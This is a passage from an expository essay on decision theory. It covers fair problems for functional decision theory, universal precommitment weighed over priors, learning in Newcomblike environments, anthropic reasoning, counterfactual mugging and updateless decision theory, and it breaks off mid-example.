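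Finally, the outcome must depend on behaviour in "the dilemma at hand". Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They consider this unfair because it punishes an agent in one problem for acting rationally in another.

The definition of a fair problem doesn't specify where one problem ends and the next begins. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem on Monday, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and knows that a mind reader who is never wrong will visit on Tuesday. Taking one box is worth $990,000 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. Taking both is worth $11,000 on Monday and $1,000,000 on Tuesday, or $1,011,000 in all. If we treat the two days as one problem, the problem is fair. An FDT agent takes both boxes and does as well as any other agent. If we treat them as two problems, Tuesday's is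 unfair. An FDT agent that learned about the mind reader only on Tuesday would miss out on the $1,000,000, because it had no reason to take both boxes on Monday.

Judging universal precommitment one problem at a time ignores any losses that an agent's behaviour in one problem causes it in another. Those losses matter to someone deciding whether to adopt the policy.

### Acting differently from a copy

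In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a difficulty that their informal definition does not address. In their example, someone has a copy of Fiona, the paper's FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl, the paper's CDT agent, may win.

Suppose the agents choose between a red button and a green one, and the person running the game pays $100 to anyone who presses the button that Fiona's copy does not press. If the copy presses red, green pays $100 and red pays nothing, whoever is playing. The problem seems fair because the outcome depends only on which button the agent presses. But Fiona gets nothing whichever button she chooses, because her copy chooses the same one. The short argument for FDT fails because Fiona cannot know f before she decides, since she would have to know which button she was going to press to know which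 one pays.

Fiona can improve her chances by tossing a coin, but some other agent will still do better. The person running the game can base the payout on the copy's probabilities instead of its actual choice. Green pays if the copy is at least as likely to press red as green, and red pays otherwise. Fiona then has at most a one-half chance of pressing the button that pays, so she expects at most $50. An agent that always presses that button gets $100.

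Yudkowsky and Soares say the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's in a game where the goal is to act differently from Carl. But they do not know how to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, or whether a match always exists. Calling Fiona's beliefs inaccurate because she does not know what her copy will do would make the requirement of accurate beliefs much stronger than it looks, since an agent that is still deciding can hardly be expected to know its own decision.

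A later commenter in the LessWrong thread proposes a different restriction. Predictors could use a perfect oracle to learn what an agent will do, but they could not read the agent's thoughts or find out that it acts that way because it uses FDT. The commenter doubts that anyone could then construct an anti-FDT environment. This would restrict predictors considerably, because *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* defines "predictive dilemmas" as those in which one agent can predict another through some sort of direct access to its decision function, and a predictor with that much access could easily find out which theory the agent uses.

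Whether the proposal works depends on what predictors may ask the oracle. If they may ask about any agent, they can ask what Fiona would do and then run the button game against everyone. If they may ask only about the agent in front of them, they can still ask how it would act in other problems. An agent that takes one transparent box, refuses mechanical blackmail and smokes despite the lesion is very probably an FDT agent, and a predictor could punish it for being one. To prevent both, the oracle must answer only about the current agent in the current problem. The short argument then works again, but this restriction is another version of the fairness condition.

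### Fairness in provability logic

Some researchers have made fairness precise by modelling agents and environments as formulas in provability logic, which describes what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. They study a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that chooses policies by its prior. This "modal UDT" searches for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second-best, and so on. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The researchers call a decision problem "provably extensional" if one can prove that any two agents with the same actions get the same outcome.

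*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that for each fair problem of this kind, and each rival decision theory of the same formal kind, some version of modal UDT does at least as well as the rival. That version needs a proof system strong enough to prove what the rival chooses and what it gets. The theorem does not identify one agent that succeeds on every fair problem. Each version of modal UDT fails on some problem much like Fiona's button game, where a version with a stronger proof system could work out which button the weaker one presses and press the other.

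The guarantee also depends on the environment responding to what the agent actually does. It fails for some simple problems in which the environment responds to what it can prove the agent will do, which is closer to prediction. For at least one pair of such problems, no decision theory of this kind can get the best result in both.

### Classes of problems

Daniel Hintze's thesis *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) compares decision theories across classes of problems. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, summarises it as showing that UDT dominates the other known decision theories, including *timeless decision theory* (TDT), which itself dominates CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presented TDT as an extension of causal methods in which the agent represents itself as a computation that other things may depend on. A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's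 problem, but unlike a UDT agent, it treats its observations as given.

Dominance here has to be defined relative to a class of problems, because the argument from the two drivers rules out a policy that does at least as well as every other in every possible environment. One natural way to divide problems into classes is by what the payoff may depend on.

| What the payoff may depend on | Theories suited to the class |
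|---|---|
| Only what the agent's act causes | CDT, EDT, TDT, UDT and FDT all agree |
| The act, and forecasts of that act, given what the agent has actually observed | TDT, UDT and FDT |
| What the agent would do after any observation it might have made | UDT and FDT |

Each class contains the ones above it. The $1 or $100 box belongs in the last row, because what an agent would do with $1 affects its chance of finding $100. An updateless agent does better there only if we score policies before the observation, so ranking UDT above TDT assumes this scoring.

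*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* suggests that, since there is "no free lunch", an agent that optimises for a whole class of this kind may no longer be able to do well on other classes. The nesting partly answers this doubt. An agent with accurate beliefs that moves from CDT to FDT loses nothing in the first row, where the theories agree, and gains in the others, as measured by the advance score. Its losses are in problems outside the table that punish agents for being FDT agents or for what they would do elsewhere.

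It can be hard to tell whether a problem belongs in the table. In a game from *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two agents, A and B, each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent gets the number of dollars it named. Otherwise, both get nothing. B can predict A perfectly, and A knows it. A names 9. B foresees this and names 1, its best reply, so A gets $9 and B gets only $1 despite being the better predictor.

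If A has correctly forecast B's policy of giving way, the game is fair. B could have done better with a different policy, such as naming 5 whatever it foresees, because A's best reply would then have been 5. But if A named 9 only because it learned that B was a perfect predictor, and would have done so whatever B's policy was, B lost because of its abilities, not its behaviour. Soares lists a related problem as a shortcoming of UDT, because the problem seems to reward agents for being less intelligent.

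Infra-Bayesianism is a more recent attempt to handle these problems with different mathematics. An agent using it reasons with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst case. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Vanessa Kosoy said that nobody had ever fully formalised updateless or functional decision theory. She claimed that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems that motivated those theories, "or at least a very large class of those problems", in a completely formal way. Such a solution would make it clearer which problems the guarantee covers, but an agent choosing a policy for everything it might meet would still have to decide how much weight to give the rest.

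## Averaging a policy over a distribution of environments

No policy does best in every environment, so an agent choosing one policy for everything it might meet has to settle for doing well on average. In the LessWrong thread, jacob_cannell asks for a function that takes an environment and a decision algorithm and returns a utility, which is then summed over all the universes consistent with what the agent knows. This amounts to looking for the policy π with the highest value of Σₑ P(e) × V(e, π), where P(e) is the prior probability of environment e and V(e, π) is the utility of following π in that environment.

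Nobody can compute this sum for everything a universal policy covers, but one can evaluate a single rule by comparing two policies that differ only in that rule. The two policies score the same in any environment where the rule makes no difference, so the comparison can leave those environments out.

### Leaving the dollar

Suppose an agent follows the rule "if someone has told me the rules of the $1 or $100 box and I see $1, leave it". The rival policy is to take the $1 and otherwise act the same. Under either policy, the agent takes the $100 if that is what it sees.

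The person who tells the agent the rules might be lying, so the agent has to consider at least three environments in which it would get the same message. In the first, which has weight a, an honest predictor fills the box as the message describes. In the second, with weight b, there is no predictor, and a prankster always puts in $1. In the third, with weight c, a predictor reverses the rules in the message. If she expects the agent to take the $1, she puts in $100 with 99% probability, and if she expects the agent to leave it, she puts in $1 with 99% probability. Each weight includes the chance that the agent gets the message in that environment.

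| Environment | Weight | Expected payoff of leaving $1 | Expected payoff of taking $1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest predictor | a | $99.00 | $1.99 | +$97.01 |
| No predictor, always $1 | b | $0 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Predictor who rewards takers | c | $1.00 | $99.01 | −$98.01 |
| Everything else | 1 − a − b − c | the same | the same | $0 |

Leaving the dollar therefore pays when

97.01a > b + 98.01c

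Suppose the agent's prior gives the honest game 3 chances in a million, the prank 90 and the reversed game 1. Across a million such agents, leaving the dollar earns 3 × $99 + 90 × $0 + 1 × $1, or $298. Taking it earns 3 × $1.99 + 90 × $1 + 1 × $99.01, or $194.98. Leaving the dollar therefore earns $103.02 more in total, or about a hundredth of a cent per agent. If the reversed game had 3 chances in a million instead of 1, leaving the dollar would earn $93 less than taking it.

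Pranksters do much less damage than reversed predictors. If there are no reversed predictors (c = 0), the rule is worth following if a is more than b/97.01, so only about 1.02% of the messages need to come from honest predictors. If there are no pranksters (b = 0), a must be more than about 1.01 times c, so at least 50.26% of the messages must come from honest predictors.

The better policy can also look odd when judged by a single decision. Among the million agents that would leave the dollar, about 91 find one, and 90 of those have met the prankster. So when one of these agents leaves a dollar, there is about a 99% chance that nobody has predicted anything and the agent has just lost a dollar. Nearly all of the policy's earnings go to the three or so agents that find $100.

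### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

The low prior weight of games like this doesn't by itself count against the rule, because dividing a, b and c by a billion leaves the inequality true. The low weight led jacob_cannell to suspect a Pascal's mugging, but the victim of a Pascal's mugging pays in nearly every world he might be in for the sake of one very unlikely world. An agent with this rule pays only in worlds where it gets the message and finds a dollar, and those are as rare as the game itself.

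If the agent has heard the message but has its eyes closed, then with the weights above it gives the honest game a probability of 3/94, or about 3.2%, and expects to gain $1.10 by adopting the rule. The two policies rank the same as they did before the agent heard the message, because the message rules out only environments in which both policies score the same.

An environment can affect the comparison without producing the message if someone in it reacts to the rule. A mind reader might fine people $100 for being disposed to leave the dollar, even if she never offers them a box. If such mind readers had as much weight as the honest game, the rule would no longer be worth following. But others might reward the same disposition, so the critic would need a reason to expect more fines than rewards.

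The other part of jacob_cannell's objection, that opposite environments probably cancel out, is stronger. If a and c are equal, the rule changes the agent's total by 97.01a − b − 98.01a = −(a + b). The two predictors' payouts cancel and only the lost dollars remain, so the agent should take the $1. Anyone who defends leaving it must therefore claim that honest predictors outweigh reversed ones by more than 1%.

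That claim is easier to defend than it may seem, because most reversed games do not count towards c. If a predictor rewards takers and says so, the agent receives a different message and takes the dollar. A reversed game counts only if the predictor fills the box by one rule and describes the opposite rule. In ordinary life, people usually describe the rules of a game accurately. But we know this from experience, and whether the agent may use its experience when it imagines an earlier commitment is a separate question.

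The charge of Pascal's mugging does seem to hold if the stakes can grow without limit. If the $100 becomes $1 billion and there are no reversed predictors, the rule pays even with about 980 million pranksters for every honest predictor, so an agent that values every dollar equally would leave the $1 on almost anyone's word. Being updateless doesn't cause this, because a causal agent with the same values would also give $1 to a stranger who promised it $1 billion tomorrow, as long as it thought the chance of being paid was better than one in a billion.

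### Where the weights come from

It is hard to say what a, b and c should be. According to Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with sufficiently complete and consistent preferences already has such numbers, even if it doesn't think in terms of probability. They consider an agent that has an opinion on every contract that pays or costs some amount depending on which event occurs. They assume the agent accepts any contract that cannot lose money, refuses any that is certain to lose it, and accepts any sum or multiple of contracts it finds acceptable. They prove that there is then exactly one set of probabilities under which the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected value and rejects every contract with a negative one. We could find such an agent's ratio of a to b to c by offering it bets on who filled the box. But the theorem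 permits any ratio, so two agents can satisfy the axioms and still disagree about the dollar.

A more ambitious idea is to give simpler environments more weight. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance across all computable environments. In the notation of *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the score of a policy π is

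Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(ν, π)

where the sum runs over environments ν. V is the discounted reward that the policy can expect, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual choice for the weight w(ν) is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight. This is the same weighted sum as before with a particular prior, and AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises it.

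Applied naively to the dollar example, this prior counts against the rule. A program for the prank and a program for the honest game must both contain the message, but the honest game also needs something that works out what the agent would do. If that makes it d bits longer, a is b × 2⁻ᵈ, and with no reversed predictors the rule pays only if d is at most 6. Few languages could describe a predictor in 6 bits. If the box might hold $1,000,000 instead of $100, the limit rises to 19 bits. But these figures treat each game as a separate small universe. A single program for a world full of people could produce honest predictors, pranksters and liars, and their relative numbers would depend on the details of that world.

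Program length also depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose the honest game is one bit shorter than the reversed game in one language and one bit longer in another. In the first language, a is twice c, and the rule gains on average unless b is more than about 96 times c. In the second, c is twice a, and the rule loses on average even if there are no pranksters.

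For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little. Translating programs between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and using the wrong language to predict a computable sequence causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Jan Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that maximises expected reward under this prior follows the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls close to zero.

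Experience does not correct the agent's dogmatic belief in the threat. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the normal one, so the agent never gets evidence against the threat. It could test the threat only by disobeying, and it expects to lose everything if it does.

Leike and Hutter use this construction to show that an AIXI that uses one language can score arbitrarily close to the worst possible when judged by another. They also show that for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a language that makes its score almost the best possible. This goes further than their proof that every policy is undominated, because it shows that even an average separates good policies from bad ones only relative to the weights. A suitable prior could make either a policy of taking every dollar or a policy of leaving every dollar look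 nearly optimal.

Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural and hope that their results will help others find a natural one. Markus Müller's earlier attempt to define one failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring that programs can be translated to and from an ordinary language with few extra bits is not enough, because someone would still have to choose the ordinary language and a dogmatic agent's language can meet the requirement. If the agent abandons its policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, its language can run any program written in the ordinary language with just 10 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed to translate in the other direction depends on the length of the dogma, so it is small for simple dogmas.

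These results count against calling universal precommitment optimal without specifying a prior. A defender and a critic who agree on every payoff in the table can still disagree about the dollar, and the mathematics of simplicity does not determine which of them is right. The results are no reason to prefer committing case by case, however, because an agent that buys a binding device for one foreseen problem also needs to weigh honest predictors against pranksters, and a bad prior can mislead it just as badly.

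### Environments that contain a model of the agent

Legg and Hutter's environments respond only to what the agent has done and do not take its policy as an input. Their average therefore leaves out the kind of predictor FDT was devised to handle, which responds to what the agent *would* do.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, widen the class to include environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. In one example, the environment runs the agent on an edited history in which every past reward is zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its real action matches the one it would have taken after the edited history, and −1 otherwise, so it earns rewards by ignoring its past rewards. They argue that an agent must be able to reflect on itself to do well on average across many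 such environments, and suggest using this average to measure that ability. The average is close to what a defender of universal precommitment would want to calculate, though it too requires choosing how to weight the environments.

To calculate this average, an agent would need a model of the world that includes itself. AIXI has no such model. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The most obvious repair is to use a single simplicity-weighted distribution to predict both the agent's actions and its observations. Researchers have usually assumed that this fails, but according to the paper, they had not proved it or analysed the idea in detail.

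*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a theory of agents that predict themselves in this way. Such an agent can use its model of its own behaviour to predict others who resemble it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a difficulty that such an agent has to avoid. A standard Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it knows what it will do. But to fill in the table for the dollar, it has to work out what would happen under both policies, including the one it is certain it won't follow.

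### Learning the policy by trial and error

Instead of calculating the sum, an agent that played these games many times might learn from the results which policy earns more. However, as mentioned earlier, programs that learn a value for each act can settle only on ratifiable policies (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021).

They motivate the problem with self-driving cars. Suppose that, in a trial, a car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and the trial may well favour careful driving. But once many cars always drive carefully and people know it, some drivers will cut in front of them. The trial doesn't capture this because it measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being a car that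 always drives carefully.

In their formal setting, the environment can respond to the probabilities with which the agent acts. Their version of Newcomb's problem puts numbers on the way a learner drifts into taking both boxes. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box,

expected reward for taking one box = 10p

expected reward for taking both = 5 + 10p

expected reward of the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

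The policy's reward rises with p, so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever p is, so the learner learns to take both and ends up with a reward of 5.

Their theorem covers any learner that comes to choose the acts with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. It also seems to apply to the $1 or $100 box, if we treat the predictor filling the box as a first step that depends on the policy. An agent that always leaves the dollar still finds one in 1% of its games. If it keeps experimenting, it learns that taking the dollar pays $1 and leaving it pays nothing, so it cannot settle on leaving it.

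The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she predicts the learner's act with some fixed accuracy, even when the learner is experimenting. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. The learner finds that box B is usually full when it takes one box and usually empty when it takes both, so it should learn to take one box. It goes wrong only when the predictor knows the probability of each act but not which act the learner will take. They consider this case more realistic for artificial agents, since someone who can read a program's source code may know how it randomises without knowing the outcome.

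Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value cannot converge on this policy, because it never mixes evenly. Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which a common type of learner that mixes more smoothly almost surely never converges either. They also simulated a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus. There, the smoother learner reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided that it reduced its experimenting slowly enough.

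These theorems do not cover every way of learning. A learner that stops experimenting might stay with one-boxing, since the theorem for such learners does not rule it out. An agent could also estimate its earnings as a function of its whole policy, instead of giving each act a value. Bell and colleagues think this would avoid the problem in principle, but say it remains to be seen whether it is practical. It amounts to learning the weighted sum directly, and the learner would need to try each policy long enough for predictors to respond to it. It also would not help an agent that faces a game only once, as is usual in these puzzles.

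### Reasoning about where one is

An agent might also reach the best policy by considering that it could be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causal agent with suitable beliefs about where it is (the subject of anthropics) would always be willing to follow the policy that looks best in advance.

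In the simplest case, an agent facing Newcomb's problem assigns a probability of one half to being the predictor's simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is real. Even by CDT's standard, one-boxing is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Predictors are not always perfect simulators, so Cooper and colleagues use a more general setting. The environment may contain any number of "dependants", parts whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin who reasons similarly. Each dependant has a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's action probabilities to the dependant's. The agent then divides its belief among the places where it might be, giving more weight to places that occur more often and to dependants that respond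 more strongly to a small change in its policy.

They prove that if the dependence functions are differentiable (roughly, they have no jumps or sharp corners), a causal agent with these beliefs finds a policy acceptable exactly when no small change to the policy would raise its expected payoff, calculated in advance. The policy that is best in advance always passes this test. The result extends to agents that may observe different things, with the test applied to each observation separately.

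Tapatakt's simulation argument showed that a causal agent that cares what the real agent gets should leave the dollar if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it is the predictor's model. The chance can be far higher under beliefs of this kind. Suppose the honest predictor gets her 99% accuracy by simulating the agent's response to $1 in 98% of games and tossing a coin in the rest. An agent that would leave the dollar sees $1 as a simulation in 98% of games and in reality in 1%, so on seeing $1 it should be about 99% confident that it is a simulation.

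With pranksters in the mixture, the agent is far less confident, but the answer can stay the same. With the earlier weights, and assuming that the reversed predictor works in the same way, the agent assigns a probability of about 95% to having met the prankster and only about 3% to being the honest predictor's simulation. It still expects to gain about $1.11 by leaving the dollar.

A policy can be acceptable in this sense without being any good, however. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her forming memories and will make her decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

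F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea's expected payoff is then 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². (The paper omits the square in one place, but its results include it.) The payoff is highest, at about 2.19, when p is about 0.88, and a causal Dorothea with the right beliefs is content with that policy. But she is equally content to cooperate with probability 0.36, where her payoff is lowest, at about 1.68, because the payoff curve is flat at both points and a very small change in p makes no difference. She would also be content always to defect. Her beliefs are compatible with the best policy but don't lead her to it, so she would still have to compare whole policies in advance to know which one to expect of herself.

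The method also fails when the dependence has jumps. Suppose a predictor fills box B only for agents that are certain to take one box. A tiny change in the agent's probabilities can then change whether she fills it. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs about one's location can make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent in every problem with jumps. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its choice influences that copy's act, and gives no probability to situations that its policy makes impossible. A predictor who can read the agent's exact probabilities from its source code might create jumps, but one who estimates them by running the agent many times does not, because her forecast changes gradually as the probabilities change.

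## How far back the imagined commitment reaches

An agent that acts as its past self would have committed to act has many past selves, and they did not all know the same things. In most of the problems so far, "in advance" meant just before an observation such as the blackmailer's letter, and the rules of the problem supplied the probabilities. When the rules leave this open, there are at least three candidates for the past self:

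- the *actual earlier self*, the agent as it was just before it met the problem, with the beliefs it really had;
- the *idealised earlier self*, who knows the rules of the problem but not what the agent will observe;
- the *evidence-free self*, who has observed nothing at all and has only a prior.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives a case in which the choice of past self matters. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

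0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying would be the better policy even with a heavily weighted coin, as long as the chance of heads was above 1 in 101. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying simply costs $100.

The hitchhiker who pays the driver has at least been rescued, but in counterfactual mugging the whole benefit goes to an agent in a world that the payer knows is not the real one. Under Gauthier's later rule, an agent should drop a plan if carrying it out leaves it worse off than never having adopted it, so the agent would be excused from paying. An agent that heard about the game before the toss could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, but in Nesov's problem Omega explains the game only afterward. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse.

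One of Nesov's readers offered a more familiar version. Two tickets are left in a lottery for $10,000, and one of them must win. While you are out, your neighbour spends $100 on one of the tickets for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Two people in the thread said yes, one because the ticket was worth $5,000 when the neighbour bought it. Others replied that your continuing friendship with your neighbour gives you a reason to pay him that you don't have with Omega.

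The three past selves can disagree. Suppose the agent heard at breakfast that Omega's coin had landed tails, but learned only at noon what depended on it. Suppose also that its evidence-free self thinks it is equally likely to meet Omega or "No-mega", a being that another commenter invented. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid.

| Past self | Expects from paying | Expects from refusing | Instruction |
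|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earlier self, who already knows about the tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Idealised earlier self, who knows Omega's rules but not the result | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Evidence-free self, unsure which being it will meet | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

The evidence-free self would choose paying if it thought the chance of meeting No-mega was below about 33%. (A commenter puts the limit at 9/29, or 31%, but only by counting the $100 as $1,000.)

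Nesov replied that one commits to paying $100 only in exactly the situation he described, not to anyone who asks. This does not rule out No-mega, which rewards people for refusing in exactly that situation. Another commenter argued that once Omega has appeared, its existence is nearly certain while No-mega's is still very unlikely. That is true, but it relies on having seen Omega, and the evidence-free self has not seen it. A third commenter made this objection, saying that an updateless agent is supposed to set its policy and never update it.

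### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai based updateless decision theory (UDT) on something close to the evidence-free self. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits him with inventing the theory and traces it to his post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code and to a string of bits, X, that represents all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string, Y. Most theories would have it use X to update its beliefs before choosing. Under UDT, it skips that step and works out, for each Y, how things would probably go if it returned Y on receiving X.

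Dai later revised the theory so that the algorithm chooses its response to every input at once. In the formal version by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum is over the ways things could go, E. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability the algorithm assigns to E, supposing that it implements f. The algorithm finds the mapping with the highest total, f*, and responds to X with f*(X). Finding f* doesn't depend on X, so the algorithm needs to do it only once. In the counterfactual mugging, a mapping that sends "Omega says tails" to "pay" scores $4,950 more than one that sends it to "refuse", provided that M assigns equal probability to heads and tails and none to beings like No-mega.

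The revised theory is very close to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent picks a whole policy. In her AXRP interview, Vanessa Kosoy treats "functional decision theory" as another name for UDT. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin instead use "updatelessness" for a way of planning that can be combined with either EDT or FDT, and "UDT" for one particular theory that plans this way.

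FDT and UDT can still disagree about how far back the imagined commitment reaches. In equation (4) of the FDT paper, the agent's decision function takes both a probability distribution P and an observation x. An FDT agent pays Omega if it treats the tails as its observation and its P gives heads and tails equal chances. If it learned about the tails earlier and has already updated P, it refuses. The equation doesn't specify what belongs in P and what belongs in x. Dai avoids the question by putting everything the agent has ever learned into X, but then the agent's choice depends entirely on the prior that remains.

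### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

In a postscript, Nesov asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse. Practically no branch then contains the $10,000, and heads was possible only in the sense that the agent had not known how the coin would land. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied uses this case against MacAskill's global CDT, because someone who evaluates dispositions causally after learning that the coin landed tails will ignore the heads world, which was never going to be real. Schmied thinks that a simple version of FDT, modelled on timeless decision theory, also does worse here than the great commitment.

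Forum writers have discussed a purely mathematical version since 2009. Suppose that Omega picks the billionth digit of pi without checking it. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000 to any agent that would have paid had it been odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a chance of one half and would commit to paying. Then it calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, and Omega asks for the $100.

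An agent that has updated on the answer refuses, as in the coin case, because it now gives an even digit no probability and paying can only cost it $100. With the coin, the agent can return to its beliefs from before the toss by ignoring what it saw. That doesn't work for the digit, because a standard Bayesian agent is certain of every mathematical truth before it observes anything. Even without evidence, it is sure that the digit is odd, expects to lose $100 by paying, and refuses. To reach the decision to pay, the agent has to consult a past self that had no evidence and also hadn't worked out whether the digit was odd or even.

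To be updateless about such facts, an agent would need probabilities good enough to plan with for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It would also need to work out what Omega would do if the digit were even, which means reasoning from an impossibility, as FDT already requires. Macé and colleagues list both problems as unsolved, along with whether and how an agent should update on logical evidence.

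The agent also needs to decide which mathematics to disregard. Suppose Omega asks for $100 and says that it would have paid $10,000 if 7 had been even. Few people would pay just because a sufficiently ignorant past self would have agreed to the deal. Yet whether 7 is even differs from whether the billionth digit of pi is even only in how easily we can check it. The agent cannot disregard all its mathematics either, because it needs some to work out that an expected gain of $4,950 is better than nothing.

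One could use Meacham's formula for an agent that is unsure of its initial credences. If the agent thinks those credences were equally likely to have left the digit open or to have already settled it as odd, the formula averages $4,950 and −$100. Paying is then worth $2,425, so the agent pays. But this leaves open what probability the agent should give to having once been ignorant.

### Ignorant past selves

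An agent that defers to an early self with bad probabilities may never escape them. Suppose an agent's prior made No-mega three times as likely as Omega. Under this prior, refusing earns $30,000 for every $4,950 that paying earns. If the agent then meets Omega a hundred times, with a fresh coin each time, and never meets No-mega, it will refuse every time, even though paying whenever Omega asked would have earned it $495,000 on average. An updating agent would soon conclude that No-mega didn't exist. The updateless agent can conclude this too, but it still chooses its policy using the prior's weights.

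Meacham partly answers this objection in the second part of footnote 34, by pointing out that a strategy in cohesive decision theory can depend on what the agent has learned. For example, it can include carrying an umbrella if the agent has come to expect rain. This is enough for ordinary learning, but it doesn't help the agent above. That agent's strategy could take account of a hundred meetings with Omega, but by its initial credences the best response to those meetings is still to refuse, because of what No-mega would have paid.

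The seriousness of the problem depends on which initial credences the agent defers to. In the fourth part of the footnote, Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences". The first is the credences the agent had at the very start, which makes him uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use someone's first credences rather than, say, their last. The second, which he finds more attractive, is the evidence-free credences he calls ur-priors. Objective Bayesians think there is only one correct ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ones. The third, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

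On the last two readings, the agent doesn't have to obey its newborn self. These readings also change what the theory requires of the agent, because it is no longer loyal to any self it actually had. Someone who likes Schmied's idea of loyalty to one's past self has less reason to be loyal to an ideal subject who never existed.

An agent that learns everything first and then decides which facts to act on could still be exploited. Its choice of which facts to ignore would depend on everything it had learned, and a predictor could take advantage of that just as if the agent had updated in the ordinary way. If the agent instead fixes the rule for ignoring facts beforehand, it is relying on an earlier self again. Defenders of updatelessness can rightly reply, as with the blindfold, that learning does their agent no harm by the standard of its prior. But the critic objects to the prior itself,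 because a self that had thought about predictors for three seconds, or not at all, is a poor guide to dealing with them.

### Revising the prior

Besides having bad probabilities, a past self may never have conceived of a possibility, in which case it gave it no probability, not even a low one. Macé and colleagues are concerned with this second kind of ignorance. They want to keep future AI systems from making disastrous commitments, and fear that a race to commit first could push such systems into committing before they have thought of everything relevant.

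The example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or dare to keep going. Alice plays against a predictor, which moves first after perfectly predicting how she would respond to each move. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare regardless, and dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare. A "crazy" predictor always dares. Alice's payoffs are as follows.

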